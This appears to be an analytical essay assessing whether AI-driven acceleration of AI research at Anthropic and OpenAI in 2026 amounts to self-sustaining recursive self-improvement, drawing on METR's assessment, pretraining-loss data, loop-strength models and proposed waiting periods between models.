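Davidson and Houlden's simulation replaces each human researcher with AI labour worth about 900 people, if speed counts the same as numbers. With that figure and an elasticity of one half, AI has to take over about 98.5% of tasks before loop strength passes one if r is 1.2, over 97% if r is 2, and about 95% if r is 4. With constant weights, the threshold would be 83%, 50% and 25% of research effort for the same three values of r. So the stronger the bottlenecks from people, the less the uncertainty about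 r matters, as long as r is above one. Good's inference from a machine that surpasses people at everything would fail in general but be close to the truth in this case.

But this defence works only if people are the only bottleneck. If one kind of thinking can't replace another, it is hard to see why thinking should replace experiments. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and useful experiments don't need less compute as software improves. Then the same low elasticity that makes the last human task the bottleneck makes experiments the bottleneck as soon as people are no longer needed, and s falls again as AI work grows. A defender of the milestone has to explain why a lack of additional experiments wouldn't hold research back in the way that losing its last few people would.

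However, more capable AI might improve the conditions on which the threshold depends. Human judgement may be irreplaceable only because current AI lacks it, and the need for experiments may shrink as AI gets better at predicting their results. A system far more capable than any researcher might also find new methods that raise the limit in Burtsev's model, or make better use of the chips it has. If so, at some level of capability AI might accelerate its own development at almost any well-equipped company.

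The models do not rule out a decisive capability milestone, but reaching one requires more than matching human researchers, because the AI must keep finding new savings and new directions. A company could look for this by holding its chips constant and recording how many experiments each successive model needs to confirm an improvement of a given size. If that number kept falling even as improvements became harder to find, the case for a decisive milestone would be stronger.

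## Applying the tests to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI released its pretraining record later that month. Anyone judging whether self-improvement has become self-sustaining at either company has to work from METR's assessment and OpenAI's record.

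### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

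METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Weighing all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

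METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can examine the index scores but not most of the reasons for these other judgements. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore the informed opinion of people who saw the data rather than a repeatable measurement.

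### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted a method that OpenAI had adopted earlier. The pseudonymous forum user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups and reached Anthropic later, AI's help with research need not have caused either. This would also explain why the best scores in the industry have not sped up twice, to four times their original pace.

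Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. OpenAI's faster trend then stayed roughly constant. A change of method can evidently double the pace for a year or more, so the persistence of Anthropic's faster pace is weak evidence of feedback.

This explanation fits part of what METR and Anthropic believe. In its August risk report, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". The dispute is therefore mainly about what kept the pace high in 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

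Larger models may also account for some of the rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. METR had argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the rise, and Mowshowitz notes that scores from unreleased models make the jump-only explanation hard to defend. Including those models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump combined with a smaller lasting acceleration still fits the data reasonably well.

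### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI tested 13 base models (models that have only been through pretraining), from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, or about seven times as fast. Other fits make the later decline between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

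The contrast is so large partly because loss had been declining so slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, but mostly through post-training. In early December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and, as Techkoll reports, made the similar point that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised index scores while hardly changing loss.

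The capability indexes show no corresponding break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much they relied on this skill rather than on better prediction. If so, OpenAI may have changed the source of its progress in 2026 without changing its overall pace much. The indexes could also be missing a change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

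The break may instead reflect the two-year research backlog that gw describes. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, similarly. Five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI would also have had time to train a larger model on chips it had not yet fully used.

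The timing supports gw's account of how the break began. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing power for AI coding came mostly in the first half of 2026, but much of the research behind a model from February or March must have come earlier. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed.

Some of the flat stretch before 2026 may be an artefact of measurement. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and OpenAI reports loss per token. Starting with GPT-4o, it divided text differently. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and loss figures not corrected for this would hide some of the progress made around that time. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little test data.

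The same problem makes it hard to compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token without improving the model. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before.

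### People still in the loop

Neither company had a self-improvement loop that ran without people in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers. At OpenAI, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the longer tasks its coding agents completed.

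Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the gain from the company's internal models at about 12 times. Even if that is accurate, the estimate is for people working with AI, so it does not show how well the models would do alone.

Neither company has published how many AI proposals its researchers reject, or how comparable projects turn out without researchers. People could also remain involved while contributing less and less. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that, as Claude speeds up the work, the company might lose sight of some of its own processes, to the point where people would struggle to understand and control them.

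Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research there might be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. This forecast is a reason to repeat the test in 2027, but it does not change the result for 2026.

### Anthropic's decision about its own milestone

Anthropic has met a capability milestone by its own determination. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI research that a doubled rate of progress can meet, provided AI is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. Zinner traced how the company's description of its position changed over three versions of the prospectus:

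- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and by what it expected of future models.

The last version makes clear that Anthropic did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not believe that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was judging only Mythos 5.2 in the system card, whereas in the prospectus it also took future models into account.

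Cotra had gone further on November 6, comparing METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluding that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The index data alone can't confirm this, because the central estimate of 1.9 is just under two and the interval extends well to either side.

Since the summer, it had been hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was slightly below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly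 two" would have been a better description than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

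The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters to a company deciding whether its policy applies, but it has little bearing on whether progress is sustaining itself, and no measurement here is precise enough to distinguish the two numbers. Anthropic's reliance on expectations is practical because by the time scores show a doubled pace, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the decision. METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it was not allowed to share, and Anthropic has not specified which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

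OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, not Critical, for self-improvement. A sevenfold faster fall in pretraining loss does not amount to the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical, because that speed-up refers to the time between generations of finished models and is measured against a different baseline.

### Why a doubled pace is not a loop strength

METR's figure of 1.9 is a speed-up multiplier, so it can't reveal how much AI's help grows as models improve.

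Two hypothetical companies have the same average speedup over a year. One gets its first useful coding agents in October 2025, and its progress immediately becomes 1.9 times as fast. Later models don't increase that speedup. At the other, progress is 1.3 times as fast in October 2025 and 2.5 times as fast a year later, because each new model helps more than the last. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, both companies gain about 29 points over the year.

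It might be hard to tell which company was which from the year's scores, even on close inspection. After six months, the companies' scores would be only about two points apart, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of one leading model, Claude Fable 5, is seven points wide. In METR's graph, dprkay found pairs of models that differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points even though they seemed to be versions of the same base model.

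Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress speeds up with no growth in computing power. Suppose growth in training compute used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and has continued at its old rate. Progress is now 1.9 times its old pace, with training compute supplying 0.5 of that and software 1.4. If the company's computing power stopped growing, progress would immediately drop to 1.4 times its old pace, and the number of experiments researchers could run would also stop growing.

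Feedback well below one can produce a lasting speed-up of this size as long as outside inputs keep growing. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that by about 1.6. A loop strength of roughly 0.4 would eventually produce that multiplier. With the same 80% share, even the top of METR's interval, 2.8, would eventually require a loop strength of only about 0.5.

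These values apply if the pace has settled. If it is still climbing, the same multiplier could be an early stage of much stronger feedback. METR's finding therefore shows that AI's help has probably become large, but not whether it is strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

### Measurements that could tell the difference

Each hypothetical path below gains 29 points in the year to October 2026, with outside inputs growing steadily. In the two paths with feedback, a round of improvement takes half a year, so each rise in the half-yearly gain is 0.5 times the previous rise in one path and 1.2 times in the other.

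| Half-year ending | Points gained: better tools once | Points gained: loop strength 0.5 | Points gained: loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| October 2026 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| April 2027 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 22.2 |
| October 2027 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 28.6 |

The two paths with feedback are identical in the first year. In April 2027 their scores are about three points apart, which is within the uncertainty of a single score, and by October 2027 they are about 12 points apart. Evidence that the pace is still rising could therefore arrive well before evidence that feedback exceeds one.

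The scores would have to come with figures for research inputs over the same periods, to rule out an acceleration caused by buying chips faster. The figures should list training, experiments and running AI workers separately, because each affects progress differently. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would add a direct measurement of what a newer model contributes.

Anthropic already has much of this information. METR says that what it received from the company included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, scores of internal models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Publishing even a rough range for the growth of each input would help outsiders interpret the index.

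Successive headline figures are weak evidence that the speed-up is rising. In the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The system card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR then found 1.9. At least the last increase reflects the inclusion of more unreleased models, and METR's interval covers all three numbers.

### Cotra's extrapolation

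Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because it implies that AI is helping much more than the doubled pace suggests. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need about ten times as much labour to keep overall progress at twice its old pace. Better models should speed the researchers up further, so the next models would arrive sooner. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence.

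A simplified calculation shows how compounding could lead to such an early date. Suppose the pace doubles with every 29 index points. Anthropic gained the last 29 points in a year, at about twice the old pace. The next 29 would take six months, the 29 after that three months, and so on, so any number of steps would fit into the coming year. If every 29 points instead raised the pace by the same amount, from two to three and then four times the old pace, the next 29 would take eight months, and the coming year would bring about 48 points. If the pace stayed where it is, the year would bring 29. METR observed only one doubling, which is compatible with all three scenarios.

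Compounding at that speed requires each new model to raise the pace by as large a percentage as the last, even as ideas get harder to find. Extra labour also has to remain useful, as it does in the formula Cotra uses, when the supply of experiments grows much more slowly. Finally, because the index mostly tracks well-specified tasks, progress on them has to carry over to everything else that superintelligence would involve.

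Cotra's figures do not establish that feedback is strong enough. With labour counting for half of research effort, ten times as much labour raises total effort about 3.2-fold. Spread over the year's 29 points, that is roughly 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires 15% per point, or 7% if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If nearly all the help came with the last ten points, each of those points added about 12%, which exceeds the 7% requirement but not the 15% one.

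The forecast still deserves attention, because some well-informed people had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's failure to find a bottleneck also supports the forecast, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Together these make a rapid acceleration more plausible than it seemed a year earlier, but they are not enough to show that one has begun.

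### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic has proposed slowing the loop before anyone knows how strong it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait before a significantly more capable new model can work on AI research, and it argues for a longer wait across the industry.

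The wait lengthens each round of improvement, and it has a larger effect when rounds are short. A 14-day wait reduces the number of six-month rounds in a year from 2 to about 1.9. It would reduce the number of month-long rounds from 12 to about 8, and the number of week-long rounds from 52 to about 17. No more than 26 rounds could fit into a year, however fast the research became. With a 90-day wait, the maximum would be about four.

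Like any delay, the wait does not by itself change loop strength. Meanwhile, the company can keep using its previous model for research.

That last point could make the waiting period useful for measuring how much a new model adds. Anthropic could record what its teams achieve with the old model during the 14 days and compare this with the weeks after they switch, while its staff and chips stay nearly the same. One switch would reveal little, because two weeks is short for research and people need time to learn what a new model can do. Records from several switches could show whether each new model adds more than the last.
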